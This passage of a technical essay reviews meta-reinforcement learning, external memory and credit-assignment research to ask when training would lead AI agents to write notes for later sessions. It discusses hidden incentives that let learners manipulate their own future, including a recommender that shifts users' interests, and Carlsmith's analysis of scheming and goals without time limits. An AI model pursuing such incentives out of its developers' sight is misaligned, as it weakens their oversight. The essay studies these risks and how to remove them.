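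This is probably the closest of the 2016 experiments to the problem of the note. Pulling the eleventh lever is a waste unless the agent can interpret the payout, which it can only learn to do by pulling the lever. Training on reward solved this problem, but the conditions were easy. An agent choosing at random pulls the informative lever about once in eleven tries, and it can use the information one step later. Wang and colleagues also gave each possible payout its own input to the network to make learning easier, and early in training they added a term that favoured varied actions. An agent working on software chooses among far more actions, and it may use a note thousands of steps after writing it.

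### Where training falls short of the incentive

According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the learned method approaches the best possible one for the given tasks if the network is expressive enough and the optimisation finds the global optimum. The results of Duan and colleagues suggest that the second condition is harder to meet.

With 5 levers and 10 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent collected an average reward of 6.7, about the same as the Gittins index at 6.6. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

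Longer series caused similar trouble in tasks where actions also change the agent's situation. Duan and colleagues generated random problems with ten states, five actions and ten steps per attempt. With 10 attempts per problem, their agent scored 156.2 and the best human-designed method scored 150.2. With 100 attempts, the agent scored 1,913.7 and the best human-designed method scored 1,973.9. They suggest that the outer loop's problem gets harder as the number of attempts grows. As the lever example shows, the incentive to learn also grows with the length of the series, so the incentive was strongest where training did worst relative to the alternatives.

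Luck also affects whether training produces in-context learning. Wang and colleagues adapted a classic experiment in which a monkey chooses repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hides food. After enough practice with different pairs, the monkey needs only one choice to learn which object in a new pair to pick. In the computer version, the agent turned its view towards one of two photographs on a simulated screen and received a reward of 1 or −1. Successful agents picked the right photograph from the second choice onwards, even with photographs they had never seen. But even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level, and only 26% did with a simpler network. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so incentives alone can't explain why some succeeded and others failed.

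### Adaptation as a by-product

Duan's and Wang's groups wanted agents that learn, but OpenAI saw something similar in a project with a different aim. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation and then used it to control a real five-fingered hand. Simulated physics never quite matches real physics, so they generated randomised simulated environments of steadily increasing difficulty, which made the policy transfer to the real hand much better. They also report that policies with memory showed "clear signs of emergent meta-learning" at test time.

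The lever argument probably explains this. If the cube is more slippery in some simulated environments than in others, a policy that infers how slippery it is from the first few grips will handle it better for the rest of the attempt. The ordinary reward for turning the cube therefore also rewards making that inference. The researchers had built memory into the policy, but they varied the environments to make the policy robust.

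### Which conditions exploration needs

Reinforcement learning methods usually build in exploration, for example through random actions or a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore anyway under three conditions. The environment must have recurring structure, so that early discoveries stay useful. The agent must have memory. Training must assign credit over long horizons, so that a later reward can reinforce the action that made it possible. They then removed the conditions one at a time.

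Their first environment had three levers, each of which gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability. After every pull, new probabilities replaced the old ones with probability $1/n$, so a set of levers lasted $n$ pulls on average. The second was a grid with holes and a goal. An agent that reached the goal in $t$ steps received a reward of $1/t$, and a grid lasted $n$ attempts on average. They controlled memory by setting how many recent tokens the agent could use. On their scale, 0 is the average score of random actions and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the answer.

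| Condition | Value | Three levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average repetitions, $n$ | 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| | 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| | 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory, in tokens | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| | 32 | −0.052 | |

The agent did no better than chance when it lacked either repetition or enough memory. The grid needed much more memory than the levers because each attempt at it took up more tokens. The lever agent did at least as well with 256 tokens of memory as with 1,024, so more memory wasn't always better.

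In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between attempts to zero, so training ignored everything after the current attempt. Surprisingly, this made no appreciable difference with the levers, and on the grid the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 but stayed far above chance.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their agent was doing something like Thompson sampling. That method draws a random guess at each lever's value, favoring guesses that are more plausible given the results so far, and pulls the lever with the highest guess. It tries uncertain levers fairly often because their guesses vary more. A network that predicts average rewards shouldn't behave like this, but Rentschler and Roberts think that a transformer's predictions vary with the accidental details of a long context, and vary more when there is little evidence. Consistent with this, their agent's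 choices differed widely from run to run at first and became more uniform as results came in. They acknowledge that they have no theory to establish the mechanism.

A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. When an agent with memory chooses greedily among a few levers, its behavior looks a lot like exploration, because after a lever gives no reward, the agent expects more from one it hasn't tried. In comparisons by Duan and colleagues, a rule that always pulls the lever with the best record matched the Gittins index on 5 levers and 10 pulls, with both scoring 6.6. On 50 levers and 500 pulls, the rule fell well behind, scoring 402.8 against 463.7. A test with three levers and about thirty pulls is probably too easy to show whether long-horizon credit matters.

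Even with this result, agents therefore still need long-horizon credit to learn to write notes. Writing a note is like pulling the eleventh lever, which lowers reward now and raises it only through what the agent does later. Thompson sampling missed that lever, so an agent that imitated Thompson sampling by accident would probably miss it too.

Two features of the experiment also limit what we can conclude from it about reward alone. First, the agent was Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model that had already learned to use its context from training on text before Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned it by meta-reinforcement learning. Second, the fine-tuning used records of uniformly random actions. These included plenty of pulls of each of the three levers, but uniformly random tokens would almost never contain a usable note.

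### What such agents store

An agent that learns within a task could store either a plain record of events or the conclusions it has drawn from them. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked inside a three-layer transformer trained on 5 by 5 grids and tree-shaped mazes. The model received a record of exploration in a new environment, then had to choose actions from a given starting point. The study provides evidence about what a network keeps in memory once it has learned to adapt, but it can't show that reward alone would produce the same result, because the training examples contained the optimal actions.

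In the grids, the model came close to the maximum return once the record contained a single reward. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, often through places missing from the record. Random actions would do so in 2%. The model must have inferred something about the layout and used it.

Fang and Rajan traced this to the model's internal representations of earlier tokens, which held intermediate results as well as raw experience. The model computed these results while reading the record and retrieved them when it had to act. Its method differed from both standard approaches in reinforcement learning, which are to learn the value of actions directly or to plan with a model of the environment.

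This probably means that passing only a raw record of events from one session to the next would lose much of the benefit, because the new session would have to do the same work again. The most valuable notes would contain conclusions, which take more skill to write.

### Reading a trail

In all of these experiments, the network or its context held the memory, and the researchers made sure that it persisted. To remember things across sessions, an agent needs a channel outside its context. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) asked whether the environment can replace some of an agent's own memory when the agent isn't instructed to use it that way.

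Their central concept is the artifact, an observation that guarantees something about the past. Observation $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if seeing $o$ at time $t$ makes it certain that $o'$ came at some earlier time $t'$:

$$\mathbb{P}(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1.$$

For example, a reader folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees a folded corner, she can be certain that she saw the page unfolded before, so she doesn't have to remember it.

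The Artifact Reduction Theorem makes this precise. Let $H$ be a history with $m$ observations, more than one, that includes an artifact. Then there is a shorter history $H'$, with $m-1$ observations, that is just as good for predicting the next observation, $X$:

$$I(X; H) = I(X; H').$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof removes $o'$ from the history and splits the information in two. With $Y$ for the removed observation,

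$$I(X; H) = I(X; H') + I(X; Y \mid H').$$

The last term is what the removed observation $o'$ adds to the rest. It is zero because $o$ is still in $H'$ and determines $o'$. The proof assumes that the artifact establishes both that $o'$ occurred and when, but a folded corner doesn't strictly establish when. If several artifacts refer to different observations, the agent can drop several observations.

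The theorem identifies what an agent could safely forget, but not whether a learner will take advantage of that, which Martin and colleagues tested experimentally. They count an agent as externalising memory if it would need more capacity to do equally well without the artifacts. They looked for cases where a smaller agent with an artifact did at least as well as a larger agent of the same design without one. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds and required significance at the 0.05 level.

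The agent had to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The agent saw the 3 by 3 block of cells around it, but it could not see walls or the goal. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and it chose its actions from the current view alone. The simplest agents calculated the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels, with 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per action. Those with fewer weights also saw a smaller part of the view.

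When the researchers drew the shortest path on the floor, the 16-weight agent reached the goal 6,467 times on average, although it was not rewarded for following the path. Without the path, it averaged 184 times and the 64-weight agent averaged 1,921. By the definition above, the smaller agent had externalised memory equivalent to at most 48 weights per action.

However, the agent hadn't made this path, so it was more like a signpost than a memory. Other markings also passed the test. With geometric landmarks on the floor, the 256-weight agent reached the goal 7,657 times, compared with 6,434 for the 400-weight agent on a bare floor. Landmarks make it easier to tell places apart, which lets an agent learn its way around with fewer weights, but they aren't traces of anything it did. The test seems to measure how much the environment helps, whether or not it helps by serving as memory.

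In another experiment, closer to memory in the ordinary sense, the agent left a faint trail wherever it went, and the trail gradually faded. The effect was much weaker and reached significance only at 256 weights. The 256-weight agent scored 7,599 with its trail, while the 400-weight agent scored 6,434 without one. This comparison slightly overstates the trail's benefit, because the 400-weight agent happened to do worse without a trail than the 256-weight agent, which scored 6,842. The trail made little difference to the 64-weight agent, which scored 2,029 with it and 1,921 without. Martin and colleagues tested only the simple agents here, because a standard deep network trained on stored past experience failed to learn a good policy in an environment that kept changing.

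Martin and colleagues emphasise that this use of the environment was unintentional, since the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal. That is true of reading the trail, which the agent learned to do, but it had no choice about making the trail, because every move left a mark. They leave it to future work whether agents can deliberately create artifacts that benefit them later.

A coding agent also leaves a record of its work automatically, including edited files and logs from the programs it runs. Reward could teach it to read those in a later session even if it never learns to write notes to itself.

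### Deciding to write

In 1999, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling's *Learning Policies with External Memory* described an agent that could choose when to write to memory. The agent had a few bits of external memory and actions to set and clear them. It saw the bits as part of its surroundings and otherwise responded only to its current observation. The researchers compared using this memory to tying a string around a finger.

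One of their tasks can be solved with a single bit of memory. A cart drives along a line from an unloading point to a loading point and back, and earns a reward when it returns with a load. It can't observe whether it is loaded, and the places in between look identical, so there it can't choose a direction from its current observation alone. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left.

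They considered two ways of adding the memory. If writing is a separate action, each additional bit adds few actions, but every write takes a step. If the agent can write while it moves, writing takes no extra step, but $L$ bits multiply the number of actions by $2^L$. They generally preferred the first option because it keeps the number of actions down. It corresponds to the note with a cost $c$ in the earlier calculation.

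One of their learning algorithms also shows how credit becomes thinner over a long attempt. When the attempt ends, it changes the value of each action in each observed situation in proportion to

$$N - \mathbb{E}[N],$$

where $N$ is how often the agent took the action there, and $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is how often it would be expected to. If the agent happened to set the bit more often than usual and the attempt went well, setting the bit gets credit. But Peshkin and colleagues point out that the changes shrink towards zero as attempts get longer. After a very large number of actions, there is little reason to give any one of them more credit than the others.

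*The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the 1999 results as promising for small problems that need only one bit, but says that the approach did not scale. It also reports difficulty with a one-bit problem, in which an agent had to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulled it down, so that moving up failed 90% of the time. A button switched the force off, but the agent couldn't see whether the force was on, so it needed to remember pressing the button. Neither of two standard learning algorithms could consistently solve this with a single bit that the agent could write freely.

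An agent can ignore its memory, so adding one never lowers the best achievable reward. Here it raised that reward, so a lack of incentive can't have been the problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues blame two properties of free-form memory. The first is the number of choices, since 20 bits that the agent can rewrite at every step have over a million possible contents. The second is that nothing keeps the record true. Suppose the agent writes "force off" before it has touched the button. It then appears to be in a situation from which it has often reached the cookie easily, so the learning algorithm predicts a high reward and gives credit to the false record. When the agent heads for the cookie, the force drags it down. The estimate for "force off" then gets worse even for the times when the record is true, and learning becomes unstable.

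Their remedy was to let the agent decide only whether to save its current observation at each step, with each new entry replacing the oldest one. The agent can therefore leave things out without being able to record an event that never happened. On the cookie task, this memory worked better than either the free bit or automatically keeping the most recent observation, because the agent could keep an important observation for as long as it needed. A variant also saves the agent's action. Across their tests, agents with these two kinds of memory usually needed less experience than an LSTM and solved some problems that the LSTM couldn't.

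Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe another group's attempt in 2016 to give agents a memory made of continuous numbers. Standard reinforcement learning failed because the reward contained too little information about how to use the memory, so the group had the agents imitate examples instead. This moved the work from degree 2 to degree 1 on the scale of how planned the behaviour was.

An agent that uses a text file as memory can write almost anything in it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token notes, and any of them can be false. However, a pretrained language model starts with a strong bias towards notes that make sense and mostly describe what happened. This bias may provide much of the benefit that Toro Icarte and colleagues got by restricting what their agent could write.

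## When the payoff of a later session reaches the learner

Premise 3 holds that training across sessions, with a channel between them, creates the same incentive for memory that text created for in-context learning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms that help to test this premise. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

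A model would score better on a test if it had memorised the answers, so it has an incentive to memorise them. Developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data. Even when training reveals an incentive, a model may not learn to pursue it, through bad luck or too little training. The behaviour can also occur for other reasons when the incentive is hidden. For example, a language model might write notes out of habit, though nothing in its training favours them.

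### A code and a note

Suppose an agent sees one of ten equally likely codes in session 1. The system then clears the context, and in session 2 the agent receives a reward of 1 if it gives the right code. Without a note the agent can only guess, so it succeeds 10% of the time. If it wrote the code to a file in session 1 and opens that file in session 2, it succeeds nearly every time, which the formulas below round to 100%. Writing the note reduces session 1's reward by $c = 0.05$.

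Let $p$ be the probability that the agent writes the note and $q$ the probability that it opens the file. A policy gradient method, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{action})\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(\text{action})$ is the probability of the action and $R$ is the reward that the method credits to it. For simplicity, let a single weight control writing, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of the log-probability is then $1-p$ when the agent writes and $-p$ when it doesn't, so the average comes to

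$$g = p(1-p)\left(\bar{R}_{\text{write}} - \bar{R}_{\text{skip}}\right).$$

If training scores each session alone, $R$ contains only session 1's reward, which is $-c$ with the note and 0 without it:

$$g_{\text{alone}} = -c\,p(1-p).$$

The reward of session 2 multiplies only the log-probabilities of actions in session 2, and writing the note isn't one of them. If training sums the two rewards, the note also raises the expected reward of session 2 from 0.1 to $0.1 + 0.9q$, and the gradient becomes

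$$g_{\text{summed}} = p(1-p)(0.9q - c).$$

With $p = 0.5$ and an agent that always opens the file, $g_{\text{alone}}$ is −0.0125 and $g_{\text{summed}}$ is 0.2125. The task and the file are the same in both cases, but the first training method discourages writing the note and the second encourages it 17 times as strongly. Both values include the factor $p(1-p)$, so both are tiny if the agent almost never writes the note.

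### Four ways to run the training

Reading the file has a gradient of its own. Let opening it cost $d = 0.02$, and let $m$ be the probability that a note left on the disk is about the code that the current session asks for. Leaving out the positive factors $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$, the pushes on the two behaviours are:

| Training regime | Push on writing | Push on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disk wiped between sessions | $-c$ | $-d$ |
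| Files left over by accident, sessions scored alone | $-c$ | $0.9mp - d$ |
| Linked sessions, scored alone | $-c$ | $0.9p - d$ |
| Linked sessions, summed return | $0.9q - c$ | $0.9p - d$ |

When the developers wipe the disk, a note can't help a later session, so there is no incentive to write it. When files survive by accident, there may be an incentive, but $m$ is probably small because the next session on that disk may be about something else. Developers who link sessions on purpose raise $m$ to 1, but the incentive stays hidden as long as they score each session alone.

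Reading is different because the effort and the benefit fall in the same session. An agent that opens a useful file gets a better score at once, and training reinforces opening it. If a company gave an agent ten tickets on the same software project and scored each ticket by that ticket's own tests, it would train the agent to read old notes and, slightly, to stop writing them, even if the company believed it was training the agent to use memory. Once $p$ fell below $d/0.9$, about 2%, reading would no longer be worthwhile either, unless useful files came from somewhere else, such as human colleagues or program logs.

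This is a large gap in premise 3. In pretraining, the error at a single token can train both halves of an induction head at once, but no gradient passes through a text file. During training, only the reward connects writing a note to its later use, and the developers decide how far back that reward is credited.

### Short-sighted learners that invested anyway

Krueger and colleagues built two small tasks to test whether learners that should ignore the future do so. In one, the learner predicts two random targets that both average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected immediate error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target has no variance at the next step, which makes it perfectly predictable. This bad prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes an error of $\sigma^2$ later, where $\sigma^2$ is the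 first target's usual variance. Like writing a note for a later session, it sacrifices immediate performance for a later gain. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never made this trade.

The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
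| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that the learning algorithm credited each action only with its immediate reward. REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, learned to defect, as the formula for $g_{\text{alone}}$ predicts.

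The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly adjusts the learning rates. They ranked the learners by their performance at the last step before each replacement. They kept the same rewards and a discount factor of zero, but in large populations the learners often sacrificed immediate reward in both tasks. In the prisoner's dilemma, they tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that cooperation required a large enough population and short intervals between replacements.

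Part of the explanation is that selection covers a longer period than the learning inside it. A learner that cooperated during the interval tends to start the last step in a better position. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted the weights to raise the summed reward of the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. Similarly, training favors writing a note only when the return covers the session in which the note is read.

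Population-based training produced cooperation even at $T = 1$, which a longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training exploits a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago. In their example, five cooperators each earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, so population-based training copies it over a second learner. At the next step, the second learner earns 0.5, but the first earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step. One step later both earn −0.5, less than the cooperators, and selection starts to remove them.

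Correlation can also mislead a single learner. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that has been cooperating mostly gets 0 for cooperating, because its previous action was usually cooperation too, and an agent that has been defecting mostly gets −0.5 for defecting. With a discount factor of zero, 10 of 30 runs ended up cooperating most of the time, and this persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. In these experiments, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of an unprofitable defection and fixed its first state as following cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

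### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues also tested a way to hide the incentive again, called context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next and lowers its own relative standing. Context swapping reduced investment to nearly the level of the plain algorithms in both tasks. The main exception was a population of 10 with replacement at every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning run produced cooperation most of the time.

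Context swapping failed in a simulation of news recommendation. A small network predicted which of ten types of article a user would click, for ten types of user. Each article it showed increased that user type's interest in the topic and affected how often users of that type came back. The network could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among learners of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy and less change at low accuracy, so only fairly capable learners seem to have exploited the incentive to change their users. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment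 become different over time, and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

In language-model training, a rough equivalent of context swapping is to assign each session to a randomly chosen project folder. The recommendation result suggests that this might not reliably remove an incentive to leave notes when the projects differ. Wiping the disk would be safer because it removes the benefit of leaving them.

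### What carries over to language models

The most transferable lesson is to check how the algorithm uses rewards, whatever unit the developers call an episode. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit such as one game or conversation, from the "incentivized episode", the period whose consequences training directly pressures a model to care about. Patel's one-token episodes are shorter than the incentivized episode because, as Carlsmith points out, training a transformer also pushes it to compute things at one token that help with later ones.

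Carlsmith raises a possible complication for sessions scored alone. A session that inherits good notes will tend to score better than expected, so training might reinforce everything the agent does in it, including writing more notes. For a plain policy gradient, this effect cancels out on average. What a session inherits doesn't depend on what the agent does in it, and the derivative of the log-probability averages to

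$$p(1-p) + (1-p)(-p) = 0.$$

The inherited reward therefore makes training noisier without pushing it towards notes. This agrees with the behaviour of the plain REINFORCE agents.

The failures of the more elaborate methods apply less well to language models. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable number and, averaged over runs, began by cooperating about half the time, whereas a language model has billions of weights and may start with a strong tendency to cooperate or to defect. Q-learning isn't the usual method for training language models, and nobody is likely to train a thousand copies of a frontier model while constantly overwriting the worst ones.

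Developers do select among whole training runs, though. Suppose a company trains eight versions of a coding agent, scores each session separately during training, and then releases the version that does best on a month-long project. A version that happened to keep better notes could be chosen for that reason, even though no gradient rewarded the notes. But choosing one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information, while training makes a very large number of updates to the weights. Carlsmith likewise expects the pressure from researchers choosing among methods to be much weaker than gradient descent.

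Generalisation from longer tasks seems a more plausible route. An agent may learn to keep a to-do file during one long session, because the file helps before the session ends, and then keep doing so when the file helps only in the next session. Carlsmith suggests that goals may not come with time limits by default. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem may still aim to have it solved after the five minutes are up. He also notes that training penalises such an aim whenever it reduces reward within the episode. For notes, that reduction is $c$, so the habit would survive longest where $c$ is close to zero.

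### Returns that span several attempts

Some developers have already trained language models with the summed return. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, they prompted it to write a reflection, which it could use in the next one. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ gets credit for

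$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of its own attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole discounted reward of a later attempt, and $N$ is the number of attempts. Setting $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to zero would score each attempt alone. Their default was 0.6, at which the push on writing in the code example would be $0.54q - c$.

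Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, success rose by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated web shop. The ordinary agents lacked the summed return, but they also trained on independent attempts and so never practised learning from an earlier one. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the summed return.

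*MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt for its improvement over the previous one. If three attempts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, their rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to the last score. An agent that maximised this plain sum could treat every attempt before the last as practice, so it would sacrifice less reward by gathering information early.

*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how the coding software company Cursor trains its model Composer on tasks that exceed its context window. When the context reaches a set length, the system prompts Composer to summarise it, and Composer continues from the summary. Training applies the final reward to every token in the chain, so it reinforces summaries that led to success and discourages those that lost something important. By Cursor's own measurements, summarising this way caused half as much error as summarising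 with a carefully tuned prompt, and used a fifth of the tokens.

Cursor's system always requests a summary and always puts it into the next context, which amounts to fixing both $p$ and $q$ in the code example at 1. The reward therefore only has to shape what the summary contains. Cursor's result is good evidence that a summed return can teach a model to write useful notes, but it doesn't show that the model would decide to write them.

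### Remembering far back and crediting far back

Summing rewards across sessions lets a later reward reinforce writing the note, but the learner still has to work out that the note contributed to that reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates this problem from memory. Roughly, a task's memory length is how far back an agent must look, and its credit assignment length is how many steps must pass before the best action starts to earn more in total than the alternatives.

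The experiment used two versions of a T-shaped maze. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which way it will have to turn, then walks down a long corridor to the junction. It has to remember the direction, but it gets a small penalty whenever it falls behind, so it finds out immediately whether each step along the corridor is right. In the active version, the information is one step to the left of the start, away from the junction. The agent must go there first, and it is rewarded for doing so only at the very end.

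Transformer agents solved the passive maze with up to 1,500 steps between the information and the turn, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformers had remembered for longer than that in the passive maze, and they did reach the junction in the active one, so Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the obstacle. Extra layers helped at around 100 steps but not at longer lengths. These were small networks trained from scratch with a form of Q-learning, so the exact limits are weak evidence about current language models.

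A notes file greatly reduces how far back an agent must remember, because the agent can open it just before it needs the information. But it doesn't shorten the delay between writing a note and getting the reward. External memory therefore solves the problem of recall, which transformers already handled well in these mazes, but not the problem of learning from delayed rewards, where they failed.

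Suppose the summed return in the code example also includes $K$ unrelated sessions, each worth 1 and each successful half of the time. Their total has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{K}$, while the note adds a net 0.85. A learner needs about 22 attempts with the note and 22 without it to detect that advantage at two standard errors when $K$ is 8, and about 89 of each when $K$ is 32. Each attempt is also about four times as long with 32 sessions, so the total experience needed grows roughly sixteenfold. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck and says that the problem gets worse as tasks become longer and more complex.

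### Training over 32 sessions

Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Memory-R2*, with up to 32 linked sessions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read long conversations and maintain a memory bank by inserting, updating or deleting entries. A separate model then answered questions from the memory bank, and the reward depended on how well its answers matched the correct ones, with a penalty for storing too much. This memory was far from unplanned, because the researchers designed the memory operations and graded their results almost directly.

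They started with GRPO, a policy gradient method that runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With memory, the attempts are no longer comparable. Suppose attempt A saves a customer's address in session 1 and attempt B deletes it. In session 5, B may update the memory perfectly and still score below A because the address is missing, so GRPO would discourage B's good update.

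Yan and colleagues made two changes to assign credit more fairly:

- They knew which session contained the evidence for each question, so they credited each session with the answers that depended on it.
- For randomly chosen sessions, they took the memory as it stood just before the session in one attempt, reran only that session several times from there, and compared the reruns with one another.

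They also lengthened the task in stages, training on at most 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. The full method scored 49.67 out of 100 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. It scored 46.62 with standard GRPO in place of their version, and 24.12 without the gradual lengthening. When they trained on 32 sessions from the start, the validation score rose to 47 and then fell to 27, while the share of required evidence missing from memory rose from below 10% to over 70%. They attribute this to early mistakes that spread through later sessions.

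Gradual lengthening thus mattered much more than the fairer comparisons. This gives some support to premise 3, because developers can lengthen tasks in stages without having memory in mind. They would be less likely to include the other parts of the method by accident. In ordinary software work, nobody has labelled which earlier session made a later success possible, and developers can rerun a session from a saved state only if they have built the training around memory. *MemPO* (2026) also adds a separate way of crediting memory, arguing that an earlier method without an explicit objective for memory could store the wrong things.

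## Whether reinforcement learning can find a behaviour nobody showed it

A policy gradient strengthens only what the model already tries, so the agent has to write a note before training can reinforce it, even when training credits the note with the reward of a later session. Premise 4 assumes that the agent will write one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model that can't produce a single correct answer gets no reward signal and reinforcement learning can't improve it.

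### The odds of a first success

Suppose an agent writes a useful note in 2% of episodes. In 5% of those, it opens the note in the next session and uses it, and it gets a reward only if it does both. The full chain then occurs with probability $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, or once in 1,000 episodes. GRPO, the method that Yan and colleagues adapted for linked sessions, compares several attempts at the same task. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one full chain is

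$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^8 \approx 0.008.$$

If the agent did each step half of the time, the chain would occur in 25% of episodes, and the chance would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^8 \approx 0.90.$$

GRPO gives attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, a credit of

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. When one attempt earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets a credit of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. The first agent would produce such a group about once in 125, while the second would produce at least one success in nine groups out of ten.

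These percentages are invented, and how often real models write and reread files would have to be measured. But they illustrate how a small change in the system can make success much more likely. If the software puts the note into the next session automatically, as Cursor's does with summaries, success depends only on the 2% chance that the model writes the note. The chance that a group contains a success then rises from 0.8% to 15%, though the model is no better at using memory.

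In real tasks, agents usually earn something without notes, so the rewards within a group rarely tie. The algorithm then has plenty to reinforce, but most of it has nothing to do with memory. In *bits per sample*, Patel suggests that this may be why trained models are so uneven. They often try simple shortcuts, so training makes these more common, while more general strategies, which they rarely try, become even rarer. For example, an agent could learn to reread the whole codebase at the start of every session. If that works well enough, it will seldom try keeping a log.

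### About one bit per episode

Patel also calculates how much a learner can find out from each attempt. Let $p$ be the pass rate, the probability that the model gives the right answer. If training shows it the right answer, it learns at most $-\log_2 p$ bits. If training only tells it whether its own answer was right, it learns at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For a few pass rates, the limits are:

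| Pass rate | Shown the right answer | Told only right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 25% | 2.00 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

A model learns most from reward when its pass rate is 50%, and above that rate it learns more from reward than from being shown the correct answer. Patel thinks that models spend most of their training far below 50%. He assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing power, whether from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. At low pass rates learning is also erratic, because most batches contain no success and the occasional success causes a large jump.

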